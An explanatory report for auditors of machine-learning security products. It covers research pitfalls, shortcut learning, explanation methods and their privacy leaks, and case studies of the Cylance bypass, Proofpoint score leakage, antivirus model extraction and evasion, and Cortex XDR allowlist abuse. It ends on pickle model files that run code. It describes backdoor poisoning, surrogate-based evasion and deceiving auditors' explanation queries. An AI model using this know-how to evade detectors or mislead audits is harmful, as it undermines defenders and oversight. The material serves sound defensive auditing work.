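Undocumented training data are harder to deal with, because even the vendor may not know what the model learned from. Security companies often buy files from platforms that accept samples from anyone and label them with many antivirus engines, according to *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020). A product built on another company's language model also inherits whatever that company left undisclosed. OpenAI described GPT-4's sources only as "licensed, created, and publicly available", according to *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025). Even with full access to such a model, an auditor would not know how good its labels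 were.

### Ten pitfalls in published research

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers published at the four leading security conferences over the previous ten years, on topics such as malware detection, intrusion detection and vulnerability discovery. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten pitfalls and resolved any doubts in the paper's favor.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent what the system will meet in use |
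| Label inaccuracy | Labels are wrong or change over time |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice |
| Spurious correlation | The model learns a shortcut |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or the threshold on the test set |
| Inappropriate baseline | There is no proper comparison with other methods, including simple ones |
| Inappropriate performance measure | The measure hides something important, such as many false alarms |
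| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers forget how rare attacks are when they interpret results |
| Lab-only evaluation | Nobody tests the system in realistic conditions or discusses its practical limits |
| Inappropriate threat model | The evaluation ignores attacks on the model itself |

Every paper had at least three of these pitfalls. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers at least in part, and data snooping 73%. Reviewers sometimes could not tell whether a model relied on a shortcut, because the paper did not try to explain the model's decisions. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found. These figures cover academic research, and vendors may do better or worse.

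Tests of the Android detector show the effect of sampling bias. Researchers often take apps from AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese markets. When Arp and colleagues kept the same 10,000 harmless apps but took all 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play, the true-positive rate (recall) fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

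The usual example of data snooping also comes from malware research. If researchers split a collection of samples at random, the model trains on some that are newer than those in the test. A deployed product can't train on future samples, and because malware changes over time, the model scores higher in the test than it would in use.

VulDeePecker is the main case of spurious correlation. Its dataset has 39,757 code snippets, 26% of them vulnerable. Arp and colleagues found that some sizes of buffer (a block of memory reserved for data) occurred almost only in harmless snippets. For example, only one of the 116 buffers of size 32 was in a vulnerable snippet. But the network cannot have learned the sizes themselves, because its preprocessing replaces every number with a generic name. A much simpler model that looked only at short runs of neighbouring symbols provides stronger evidence. It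 found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets, against VulDeePecker's 81.8% at the same false-positive rate, and had one eighteenth as many parameters. Three neighbouring symbols are rarely enough to tell whether data will fit into a buffer, so the dataset probably contains easier clues.

A simple baseline also revealed a problem in a test of the intrusion detector Kitsune, which computes 115 features for each packet. On a recording of a botnet infection, a rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows found 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune found 88.2%. The attack was very conspicuous in the recording, and harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began. An auditor can easily run this kind of check on any dataset a vendor uses to support its claims.

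### Pitfalls in research with language models

Evertz and colleagues did a similar review for language models. Fifteen researchers checked for nine pitfalls in all 72 papers that relied on these models and appeared at eight leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the instances found. Work on finding and repairing vulnerabilities had the most pitfalls.

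The most common problem was failing to identify the model. About 74% of the papers gave too little detail to show which version they had used, and none acknowledged this. The version matters because companies update models without changing their names. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 on detecting hateful posts, and the versions found 82%, 41% and 62% of the posts. All three are now old, but a product that calls a hosted model by its general name could still lose half its detections without any change to its own code.

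About 65% of the papers had, or probably had, test data in the model's training data. Language models learn from large collections of public text, which may include public test sets. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of a test set to the training data of a small code model. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall, rose by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked seven language models to complete 100 functions and 100 developers' notes from a public vulnerability dataset, given the first half of each. No model completed any of them correctly, and the researchers concluded that the models had probably not trained on the dataset. But the test detects only near-verbatim memory, so it cannot rule out a leak.

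Some models never process the code that contains the fault. In three public datasets, about half of the vulnerable functions are longer than 512 tokens (word fragments). Eight of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model that could process at most 512 tokens.

*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) tests whether language models trained to find vulnerabilities recognise the faults themselves. The models did well on traditional datasets but raised many false alarms on functions that developers had already patched. They also became less reliable when the researchers rewrote code without changing what it did. Models trained to reason explicitly depended less on superficial differences, but this may be partly because they found fewer vulnerabilities overall. An auditor can test a vulnerability scanner the same way, using pairs of functions from before and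 after a patch.

### Shortcuts in an intrusion-detection dataset

Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, looked for shortcuts in a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. It has 3,617,388 flows (summaries of connections), about a fifth of them attacks of seven types. Before training any models, they found that, apart from spoofing attacks (in which the attacker intercepts traffic by posing as another device), 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single machine. The dataset's makers had also recorded each type of attack in a separate period, so a model could do well by learning an address or a date.

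Roy and Minu trained four types of model on four sets of features. The full set had 75 features, including addresses, ports and application details. The second left out the six device identifiers, the third kept only the 55 features that describe traffic behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing, and the fourth added six timestamps to those 55. They tested the models on recording sessions not used in training, and ran each combination of model and feature set three times with a different choice of sessions. The table shows macro-F1 in per cent, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless traffic, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

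| Model | All features | No device identifiers | Behaviour only | Behaviour and timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees built in sequence) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 99.28 ± 0.42 |
| Random forest (decision trees built independently) | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 97.37 ± 1.17 |
| Neural network | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 84.07 ± 13.03 |
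| Linear model | 89.86 ± 6.42 | 89.33 ± 6.45 | 90.62 ± 7.00 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

Adding timestamps raised LightGBM's score from 92.58% to 99.28%. Its decision trees can pick out the periods when the attacks took place and then sort the traffic within them by behaviour. The neural network did worse with timestamps, and the linear model gained nothing because a single cut-off in time cannot isolate several scattered periods. A shortcut that one type of model does not use may therefore still affect another.

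The results varied a great deal between runs. Roy and Minu say that the behaviour features alone consistently outperform the full set, but LightGBM's gain of about 4 points is only half the standard deviation. Three very different models have the same standard deviation of 8.18 on the behaviour features, so most of the variation probably came from the choice of test sessions. All the data come from one testbed, so the study cannot show how the models would perform on another network.

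Detection rates varied widely between attacks, which the overall scores did not show. From behaviour alone, LightGBM found more than 99.9% of the flooding, scanning and database-injection flows, but 36% of the spoofing. Neither it nor the other three models found any of the DNS beaconing, in which malware contacts its operator through ordinary-looking look-ups of internet names.

With all 75 features, LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78% ± 4.81 of the beaconing flows, which Roy and Minu attribute to the models' memorising the attacker's address. But the behaviour-only feature set also leaves out ports and application details, so the cause is less certain. Recalls of 25%, 25% and 33.3% would give this mean and standard deviation. The identical results for three models suggest that the test sets held only a few beaconing flows, of which a model might detect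 one in four. If so, the recall of 0% is based on the same few flows. An auditor should ask for counts as well as percentages.

Roy and Minu also tried the more common method of splitting flows at random, which puts flows from the same session in both the training and test sets. LightGBM's attack recall rose by up to 14 points (without device identifiers, from 79.65% to 93.65%). Macro-F1 did not rise, because false alarms increased too.

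They blame the higher recall on leakage within sessions, but for the behaviour features, a different mix of attacks in the test set could account for the entire 5-point rise. LightGBM missed most spoofing flows, so its overall recall depends on how many of these the test set contains. When its recall on these features for each attack, with whole sessions held out, is weighted by that attack's share of the dataset, the overall figure is 94.4%, almost the same as the 94.45% from the random split.

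Such differences may explain why published comparisons of intrusion-detection algorithms contradict each other. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, cites one comparison that ranks random forests first, with 99.9% accuracy, another that favours deep feed-forward networks and a third that favours recurrent networks. Le considers the design of the evaluations the most likely reason they disagree. A vendor's claim to use the best type of algorithm therefore deserves little weight.

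### How explanation methods work

An explanation method gives each feature of an input a number for how far it pushed the model's score up or down. Some methods need white-box access. The simplest, called gradients, measures how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients compares the input *x* with a baseline *x′*, such as all zeros, and adds up the gradients of the model's score *f* on the way from one to the other:

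relevance of feature *i* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xᵢ* dα

Suppose a simple malware detector starts with a score of 0.6, adds 0.3 if an app can send text messages and subtracts 0.5 if it contains a link to Google Play. An app with both features scores 0.4. Relative to an app with neither, the features' relevances are +0.3 and −0.5, so the link is the main reason for the low score. An analyst could recognise the detector's reliance on the link as a shortcut.

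Other methods, such as LIME and SHAP, need only black-box access. They alter the input many times, for example by removing random features, and fit a simple formula to the model's outputs. SHAP weights the altered inputs so that each feature receives a fair share of the score, using a definition of fairness from game theory.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) applied six explanation methods to four security systems. In each system, features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions. A detector of malicious PDF files, for instance, gave weight to the number of boxes in US letter size. More reassuringly, the explanations for one family of Android malware pointed to the code that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

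An explanation can only suggest that a model relies on a shortcut. Confirming it takes an experiment such as the one with the Android apps, in which Arp and colleagues changed the origin of the malware and measured the drop in detection.

### Testing the explanations

Warnecke and colleagues judged the methods by six criteria. Accuracy is how quickly the model's score falls when the explanation's highest-ranked features are removed. Sparsity means that the explanation picks out few enough features for a person to read, and completeness means that the method works on every input. Stability means that the method gives the same answer each time, and efficiency means that it does not delay the analyst. Robustness means that an attacker cannot make the explanation differ from the real reasons for the verdict.

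The table gives averages over the four systems. LRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer, and LEMNA is a black-box method designed for security.

| Method | Access | Accuracy (lower is better) | Stability (overlap of top features between runs) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Black-box | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | Black-box | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | Black-box | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |
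| Gradients | White-box | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | White-box | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |

On average, more than half of a black-box explanation method's top features changed between runs on the same input. For one Android detector, these methods had trouble explaining more than 65% of the dataset, because removing features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Warnecke and colleagues rated all six methods weak on robustness, based on published attacks rather than their own tests.

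Auditors without white-box access can also train a surrogate model and apply a white-box method to it. For the Android detector, about 70% of the surrogate's top ten features matched those of the original model. The match was poorer for the PDF detector.

A feature-attribution method can also give stable results that mislead. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, point out that standard methods may query a model with traffic that cannot exist, such as a non-TCP connection with TCP flags. They compared ordinary LIME with a version that follows protocol rules, on four datasets and three types of model. In six of the twelve combinations, ordinary LIME picked the same top features every time, while the overlap between runs of the rule-following version averaged only 0.575. A measure of how well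 LIME's ranking matched the model's behaviour changed sign in five of the twelve combinations. The new version also drew its samples differently, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the rules.

Explanation methods can also contradict each other. On one dataset, the feature rankings that LIME and SHAP gave for the same neural network had a correlation of −0.137. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) adds that a small change to an input can alter the explanation even when the prediction hardly changes.

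A dishonest vendor can also exploit unrealistic queries. Warnecke and colleagues cite an attack in which the model's owner recognises the altered inputs that LIME or SHAP produces and answers them with a different model, hiding the real model's biases. An auditor with only black-box access could not easily rule this out.

### What explanations give away

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies in which attackers used explanations. Thirteen concern model extraction. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. In one study, an attacker needed ten gradient queries to build a copy of a digit classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries when the model returned only labels.

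Explanations can also help with membership inference, though the results vary widely. On one credit dataset, an attack identified 5.13% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 1%, while results in several other tests were close to guessing. In a study of images, attacks that used explanations identified 2.2% to 3.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so explanations account for only part of the improvement. The MemGuard defence did not stop these attacks because it alters only the model's scores.

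An explanation can expose a record that was never in the training data. Researchers have reconstructed customers' private inputs from SHAP-style explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Protecting the training data does not prevent this, because the leaked record is the input being explained. An explanation of why a document was blocked might therefore reveal something about the document. Most of these studies use images or general tabular data, and few concern security models.

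Opinion differs on whether better explanations leak more. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that they do. Oksuz and colleagues found no general rule, because the risk depends on whether the explanation contains what a particular attack needs. Defences have had mixed results. *DeepLeak* (2026) reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% while lowering average usefulness by at most 3.3%, according to Oksuz and colleagues, whereas a simple alteration of explanations barely affected model extraction. *Explanations Leak* (2026) also warns that privacy protection has drawbacks and recommends checking its effect on both explanations and predictions.

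Severi and colleagues showed that explanation scores can also help an attacker poison malware detectors for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the detector pass malicious files.

### Openness and secrecy

These attacks give vendors a reason to withhold explanations, but withholding them protects less than it seems to. Oksuz and colleagues describe attacks in which the attacker works out the explanations from the product's predictions alone. The backdoor attack also worked with explanations from a substitute model. Query limits slow attackers down, but attackers can spread their queries over several accounts.

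Secrecy also keeps faults hidden. Arp and colleagues could expose the weaknesses in the VulDeePecker and Kitsune tests because the data were public, and Roy and Minu needed the full dataset to discover that nearly all the attacks came from one machine. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against white-box attacks where possible, citing Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works.

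A vendor can let an auditor examine the model and data under a confidentiality agreement while showing customers only the few features that mattered most in a verdict. Stored explanations also need protection, because an attacker who steals them may learn about the files and messages they describe. Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating these explanations as sensitive data, with restricted access, encryption and limits on how long the vendor keeps them.

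## Tests and vulnerability reports on commercial products

A vendor can keep its model secret from auditors, but outsiders can still learn something about it from the product. An endpoint product puts part of its detection logic on the customer's machine, and an email filter leaves traces in the messages it handles. Outside researchers have used this information, usually without the vendor's help. Unlike most laboratory studies, their work examines products that people have bought, but the findings are harder to interpret because commercial products mix learned models with written rules, and an outsider often cannot tell which produced a verdict.

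### Cylance's preference for a video game

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT, an endpoint product that classified programs with a neural network. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm's researchers got from an ordinary copy of the product to something close to white-box access. The product's logs gave each file a score between −1,000 for the most malicious and +1,000 for the most benign. The endpoint software also contained the encrypted model and its key. The researchers found that they could run the product's own scoring code on any file they chose.

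That code measured 7,000 features of a program and passed them through three tables containing about 1.9 million weights in total. The researchers found the fault by looking at the features, without having to interpret the weights. Many of the features depended on strings, the pieces of text inside a program. The researchers also found a list of a few dozen program families that could override the model's score, including one named after a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had added the list to correct wrong verdicts, and that later training had left the model with a strong preference for text from the listed programs.

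Nobody has confirmed that history, but the model did favor text from the game. When the researchers exploited this, the score of a well-known password-stealing tool rose from −852 to +999. That text has no bearing on whether a program steals passwords, so the model had learned a shortcut, much like the Android detector that counted a link to Google Play in an app's favor.

Skylight Cyber and Cylance disagreed about how often the trick worked. Skylight Cyber reported that it succeeded with all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and close to 90% of a larger set of 384. For the larger set, SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gave a figure of over 83%, and the CERT Coordination Center about 85%. Cylance's own tests gave 50%. With 384 files, chance accounts for only about four points either way, so the two companies must have used different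 files or counted success differently. The CERT Coordination Center thought the difference hardly mattered, because an attacker would need little effort in either case.

The vendor, by then part of BlackBerry, also objected to the word "universal". It told customers that the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. But the researchers had run altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing else in the product stopped the programs. They didn't report how many such runs they made, so their account doesn't show how often the other components would have helped.

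Cylance released an update within three days and described three changes. It added controls for detecting tampering to the parser, the code that reads a file and extracts its features. It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

The CERT Coordination Center expected the update to stop the published trick and make similar ones harder to find, but it did not expect an easy solution. Machine-learning models commonly rely too heavily on specific details, and removing a few features does not fix that. The center also thought that the method of recovering the features would probably work on other vendors' products. It argued that the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave an attacker enough freedom to deceive the model, because researchers had already deceived networks of similar structure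 in face recognition and self-driving cars. This was an analogy, and the center admitted that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker. A few years later, *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), discussed below, provided some evidence by getting altered malware past five antivirus products.

On 7 September, seven weeks after the update, Skylight Cyber wrote that the trick still worked on Cylance's home edition. The vendor had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they could not verify this. Buyers told that a vendor has repaired a model should ask which of its products run the repaired version.

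### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

Cylance's model leaked because customers had it on their machines, but an email filter can also leak through what it writes into messages. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, which put its spam scores in the technical headers of emails. Someone who collected enough scores could train a copy of the classifier, study the copy to learn what the filter favoured, and write emails that scored better.

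The entry, published in March 2020, rates the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The rating assumes a difficult attack that causes a small loss of confidentiality and no harm to the system's integrity or availability. It covers the leak of the scores, but not the harm done if that leak later helps a malicious email reach an inbox. An auditor who sorts findings by severity rating could easily place a copied model among the least urgent.

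Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepts that the flaw affected every version of Email Protection but argues that it did little harm. The affected engine only looked for spam, and other parts of the product handled viruses and malware. The leaked number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block anything. The vast majority of customers also ran a second spam engine, which updated its model in real time and separately for each recipient, so nobody could copy it from a batch of collected scores. Proofpoint also changed its spam rules every five minutes.

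Much of this is plausible, but nobody tested it in public. Neither the catalogue entry nor the reply shows how closely the copy matched the filter, or how many crafted emails got past the combined engines. According to the reply, an outsider could obtain the scores when a mail system behind Proofpoint's returned a message addressed to a nonexistent recipient with the headers still attached. Proofpoint advised customers to check that recipients exist before accepting mail. It added that they could remove the header containing the scores without making the product less effective, since customers mostly used it to see how the product had scored a message.

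An auditor can check for this leak in an afternoon by reading the headers of returned mail. The leak also matters for privacy, because the stronger membership-inference attacks need scores.

### Copying an antivirus product from its verdicts

Most antivirus products report to an outsider only whether a file is malicious. This slows down model extraction but does not prevent it, because an attacker can train a surrogate model using the verdicts as labels. To reduce the number of scans, the attacker can use each version of the surrogate to choose the files whose verdicts would improve it most, a technique called active learning.

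Rigaki and Garcia (2022), in *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions*, built surrogate models by combining active learning with transfer learning, which starts from a model already trained on related data. Their best surrogates of antivirus products agreed with the product on up to 99% of files after fewer than 4,000 queries. Their surrogates of stand-alone malware classifiers also reached 99% agreement, using less than 4% of the original's training data.

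They then used the surrogates to produce malware that would evade the originals. This worked, but less often than attacking the products directly. An attacker might still prefer a surrogate, because repeated scans with a real product are slow and, when the product is online, easy for the vendor to detect. A vendor that watches for suspicious scanning can notice the attack only during the first few thousand queries, after which the attacker can work in private.

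In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a system called AVHunter to study the open-source ClamAV and ten commercial products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky, ESET and McAfee. Their dataset has 241,070 Windows programs, half of them malicious. A verdict alone gives little information about why a product flagged a file, so they scanned many altered versions of each malicious file to find the bytes on which the verdict depended. For each product they trained a neural network to predict the verdict and the position of those bytes. On files not used in training, the networks matched the products' verdicts 97.43% of the time on average and found 85.07% of the decisive bytes.

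When Yang and colleagues trained Rigaki and Garcia's two types of surrogate on the same files, the surrogates matched the products 94.67% and 94.50% of the time. AVHunter was more accurate but needed far more queries, about 67 scans per malicious file. If that average held for all 120,573 malicious files, it sent each product some eight million queries, whereas Rigaki and Garcia used fewer than 4,000. At just under two seconds per file, this takes less than three days. It was possible because Yang and colleagues ran the products on their own machines, with no limit on the number of scans.

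### What 97% agreement means

A surrogate can often agree with an antivirus product without having learned anything particular to it. The correct labels for the test files would match the product's verdicts exactly as often as the product was right, so a surrogate has learned something particular to the product only if it matches those verdicts more often than the correct labels do. For four of the products, the table compares the product's accuracy on the test files with the agreement of two surrogates.

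| Product | Product's own accuracy | Agreement, Rigaki and Garcia's transfer-learning method | Agreement, AVHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 96.67% | 95.30% | 97.29% |
| ClamAV | 93.92% | 92.93% | 96.76% |
| McAfee | 92.47% | 94.37% | 96.93% |
| F-Prot | 66.22% | 94.81% | 97.88% |
| Average of all 11 | 91.46% | 94.67% | 97.43% |

AVHunter's copy of Windows Defender agrees with the product only 0.6 points more than a list of correct answers would, and the older method's copy agrees less than the list. Most of that agreement arises because Defender is usually right. F-Prot is a better test because it misclassified about a third of the files, and the copies reproduced its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts. The attack can therefore learn behavior specific to a product, but the headline average overstates how much it learned about the accurate ones.

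An auditor who finds an agreement figure in a vendor's or researcher's report should ask for the product's accuracy on the same files, and preferably for agreement on the files the product misclassified.

### Signatures or learned models

In AVHunter's tests, an antivirus verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes in 93.26% of the malicious files, averaged over the products. This is consistent with signature matching, since changing one byte of a signature's pattern is enough to break the match. A model that adds up evidence from thousands of features would usually depend on far more of the file, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

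AVHunter's findings could be checked against the actual signatures only for ClamAV, whose signatures are public. For the 96.64% of files whose verdict could be traced to a signature, the bytes AVHunter found overlapped with that signature in 97.39% of cases. No signatures were available for comparison for the ten commercial products. The AVHunter paper does cite an earlier study of commercial antivirus software that found most detection still came from static checks, which examine a file without running it.

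The choice of files also favoured signatures. Three quarters of the malware came from two public collections released in 2020 and 2021, so vendors had had years to write signatures for it, whereas learned models matter most for new files. The products ran offline or in isolated environments, but Microsoft, for example, runs its larger models in the cloud. AVHunter is good evidence that an outsider can copy a product's verdicts on known malware, whatever produces them, but poor evidence about how easily anyone could copy the learned models inside.

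Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison three and seven months later with updated versions of seven products, leaving out four that were offline tools or had been discontinued. Average agreement fell by 1.59 points, from 97.53% to 95.94%. Windows Defender changed most, by 2.29 points, and ESET by only 0.21. But the researchers used the same test files each time, and a vendor has little reason to change its verdict on malware it already detects. The result suggests that old verdicts are stable, but it does not show whether a seven-month-old copy would predict the product's verdicts on malware that appeared in the meantime.

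### Evasion and induced false alarms

To check whether the decisive bytes mattered in practice, Yang and colleagues altered the regions identified using the copies. On average, 83.78% of the malware then got past the scanner, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two older methods that do not use information about which bytes matter. The researchers checked whether the altered programs still worked for only 48 samples, and 44 did. They tested only scanning, and a full product might have caught some of the files when they ran, so the 83.78% is best read as an upper limit.

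One of the older methods comes from *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), which tested it on 1,000 malicious files and reported success rates from 11% against Kaspersky to 71% against a Microsoft product. Three products appear in both studies, so the results that two groups of testers got with the same method can be compared.

| Product | Evasion in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* | Evasion in Yang and colleagues' test |
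|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 11.29% | 26.30% |
| McAfee | 48.81% | 30.45% |
| ClamAV | 31.94% | 6.36% |

Kaspersky does best of the three in the first test and ClamAV in the second. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues trained the method on their copies of the products rather than on the products themselves. The two tests also used different malware and product versions. A ranking of products by evasion rate from a single study deserves little trust. An auditor who measures evasion should record the files, product version and settings, and rerun the same test after each update.

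The researchers then did the reverse and put fragments of decisive content into harmless programs. Nine of the 11 products raised false alarms, on 81.33% of the programs on average. ESET and F-Prot did not, probably because their rules need more than one fragment to match. An attacker would still have to get the altered program onto the victim's machine, and the product would block only that copy, so the attack is less dangerous than a wrong verdict on the genuine version of a popular program. It could be more serious if altered files entered a vendor's training collection labelled "malicious", but the study did not test that.

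Seven months later both attacks still worked, though less well. Average evasion fell by 7.26 points, and induced false alarms fell by 7.21 points. Evasion of Windows Defender fell by 16.08 points, more than twice the average.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a product could look for signs of systematic probing and give misleading answers, choose at random between several sets of detection patterns, or update its signatures more often. They warn that some of these defences could make detection less accurate or less efficient. The first could also mislead auditors, because an auditor who scans thousands of near-identical files looks like an attacker. The auditor might unknowingly collect false verdicts unless the vendor agrees in advance to switch the defence off.

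### Language models and the product's own files

These copying attacks treat the product as a black box. An attacker who has the software can also take it apart, as the Cylance researchers did. For a long time, the main protection against this was how much skilled work it took.

Elze (2026), in *The Defensive Stack is Exposed*, reports that this protection is weakening. Staff at TrustedSec, a security consultancy, used language models to study five commercial endpoint products, and work that used to take skilled engineers weeks took days. The models mapped and summarised the software and compared versions, while a person checked their conclusions. The same approach worked on every vendor's product with small adjustments. According to Elze, an endpoint product has to keep some of its decision logic on or near the machine it protects. That may include rules, thresholds, a local model and the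 code that extracts that model's features. The customer's policy is often there too, including which folders and programs the product is set to ignore.

The report names no products, gives no measured times and has no comparison group, and it comes from a security consultancy with some interest in the conclusion. The direction of its finding is easy to believe, though, and another firm had a similar experience. InfoGuard Labs, the research team of a security company, decrypted the behavioural rules of Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR, an endpoint product. Its researchers found language models "quite effective" at interpreting the program code and said that working out the encryption was fairly simple with a model's help.

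Cortex XDR's behavioural rules, which monitor what programs do on a machine, are written by people and are not a learned model. The vendor sends them to customers in encrypted updates, and the keys appeared to be the same for every customer and version. Once InfoGuard Labs could read the rules, it found exceptions built into many of them, including a global allowlist. Any process whose command line contained a particular string was exempt from about half of the behavioural detections. The researchers could then steal credentials from a computer's memory with a well-known tool without the product reacting.

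InfoGuard's *Decrypting and Abusing Predefined BIOCs in Palo Alto Cortex XDR* also gives the history of the fix. BIOCs, or behavioural indicators of compromise, are the detection rules. InfoGuard reported the allowlist on 28 July 2025 and, to protect customers, agreed to Palo Alto Networks' request for more than the usual 90 days. By late February 2026 an update had removed the global allowlist. The old keys had also stopped working, although part of the material used to generate them was unchanged. Many individual rules still have exceptions that anyone who has read them can use.

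Audits of the learned model would have missed this, because the allowlist sat outside the model. As with the Cylance fault, an exception that spared harmless software also gave malware a way through. Vendors have good reason to write such exceptions, because they reduce false alarms. An auditor should ask for the complete list, with the reason for each entry, who approved it and when it was last reviewed.

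InfoGuard asks whether vendors should publish their rules. Elastic and HarfangLab, two other makers of endpoint products, do. Publishing the rules lets customers see what the product ignores, but less skilled attackers can read them too. Elze thinks restrictions on access mostly hurt the wrong people. Some vendors refuse to sell to researchers or require a minimum number of licences, while copies of their products turn up on university download sites and in misconfigured online storage.

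### Layered detection

Vendors usually reply to these findings that the attacked component is one of several, as Proofpoint and BlackBerry Cylance both did. The argument is reasonable. If 84% of altered malware gets past a scanner and a second, unrelated layer catches 90% of what reaches it, only about 8% gets past both.

The calculation holds only if the layers' failures are unrelated. Layers inside one product often share telemetry and an update channel, and sometimes exceptions. Cortex XDR had several rules against the theft of credentials from memory, and when researchers got round one, another raised the alarm. The global allowlist disabled them all at once. A vendor that answers a finding by pointing to its other layers should be able to show a test in which the first layer fails and the others still detect the attack.

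People outside the vendors advise keeping some layers of defense separate from the endpoint product. After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center recommended that a network detector, web proxy or email server also examine files that a machine downloads. Elze suggests controls that do not depend on the endpoint product's judgment, such as allowing only approved programs to run and basing alerts on sign-in records. Elze also proposes that buyers check which product raised their most serious alerts. If nearly all came from one product, the other layers are contributing little.

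Vendors can also use language models to look for faults in their own products, and they ought to find them first because they have the source code, the telemetry and the means to test. Elze concedes this but argues that vendors are slower to act on what they find, because testing and staged release take weeks or months, while an attacker can use a discovery within days. The two dated cases here only partly support this. Cylance released an update three days after a public announcement that came without warning, while Palo Alto Networks took about seven months after a private report. Two cases are too few to show whether publicity made the difference, but Cylance's shows that a vendor can act quickly. Buyers can ask vendors how long their last few fixes took from report to installation.

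### Do real attackers need to attack the model?

Another reply is that attackers seldom bother with models because easier methods work. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents and found no case of optimised adversarial inputs, which supports this view. So does a ransomware case that InfoGuard Labs investigated in 2026. The BravoX group got in through a remote-access service with no second login step, using an account with a very weak password. It also brought tools designed to undermine the security software, and if a group can disable a detector, it doesn't need to fool it.

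Successful evasion is hard to count because a file that a product wrongly passes raises no alarm and may never enter an incident database. The Cylance bypass did not require rewriting the malware, and the CERT Coordination Center judged that unsophisticated attackers could use it. If Elze is right about language models, finding similar faults will also take less skill than it did in 2019.

The reply is therefore more convincing for some attacks than for others. A criminal who has a stolen password has little reason to train a surrogate on millions of scans to evade one product, but one person can find a reusable exception and many can use it. An auditor with limited time would do better to start with exceptions, exposed scores and features that an outsider can easily manipulate, and leave optimised attacks on the model until later.

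## Flaws in the code, files and data feeds around the model

A security product can also fail in the software around its model. One program loads the model from a file, other code opens the emails and programs that the model classifies, and an update system sends new versions to customers. Outsiders wrote many of the libraries involved. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* describes the flaws that the security consultancy NCC Group finds when it tests customers' ML systems. Many also occur in other software, such as passwords left in source code and servers that anyone on the network can use, but others exist only because there is a model.

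### Model files that contain code

Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers. Python programs often save models with a module called pickle. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object in memory, and the computer follows them as it loads the file. One kind of step looks up a Python function by name, and another calls it. Whoever wrote the file can therefore make the computer that loads it do almost anything before the model classifies any input.

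PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, saves and loads models with pickle by default, according to the software-security company JFrog. NCC Group built working attacks on PyTorch and two other libraries, scikit-learn and Keras. Keras also offers a format that doesn't use pickle, but a model in that format can include custom functions as layers, and loading the file ran them.

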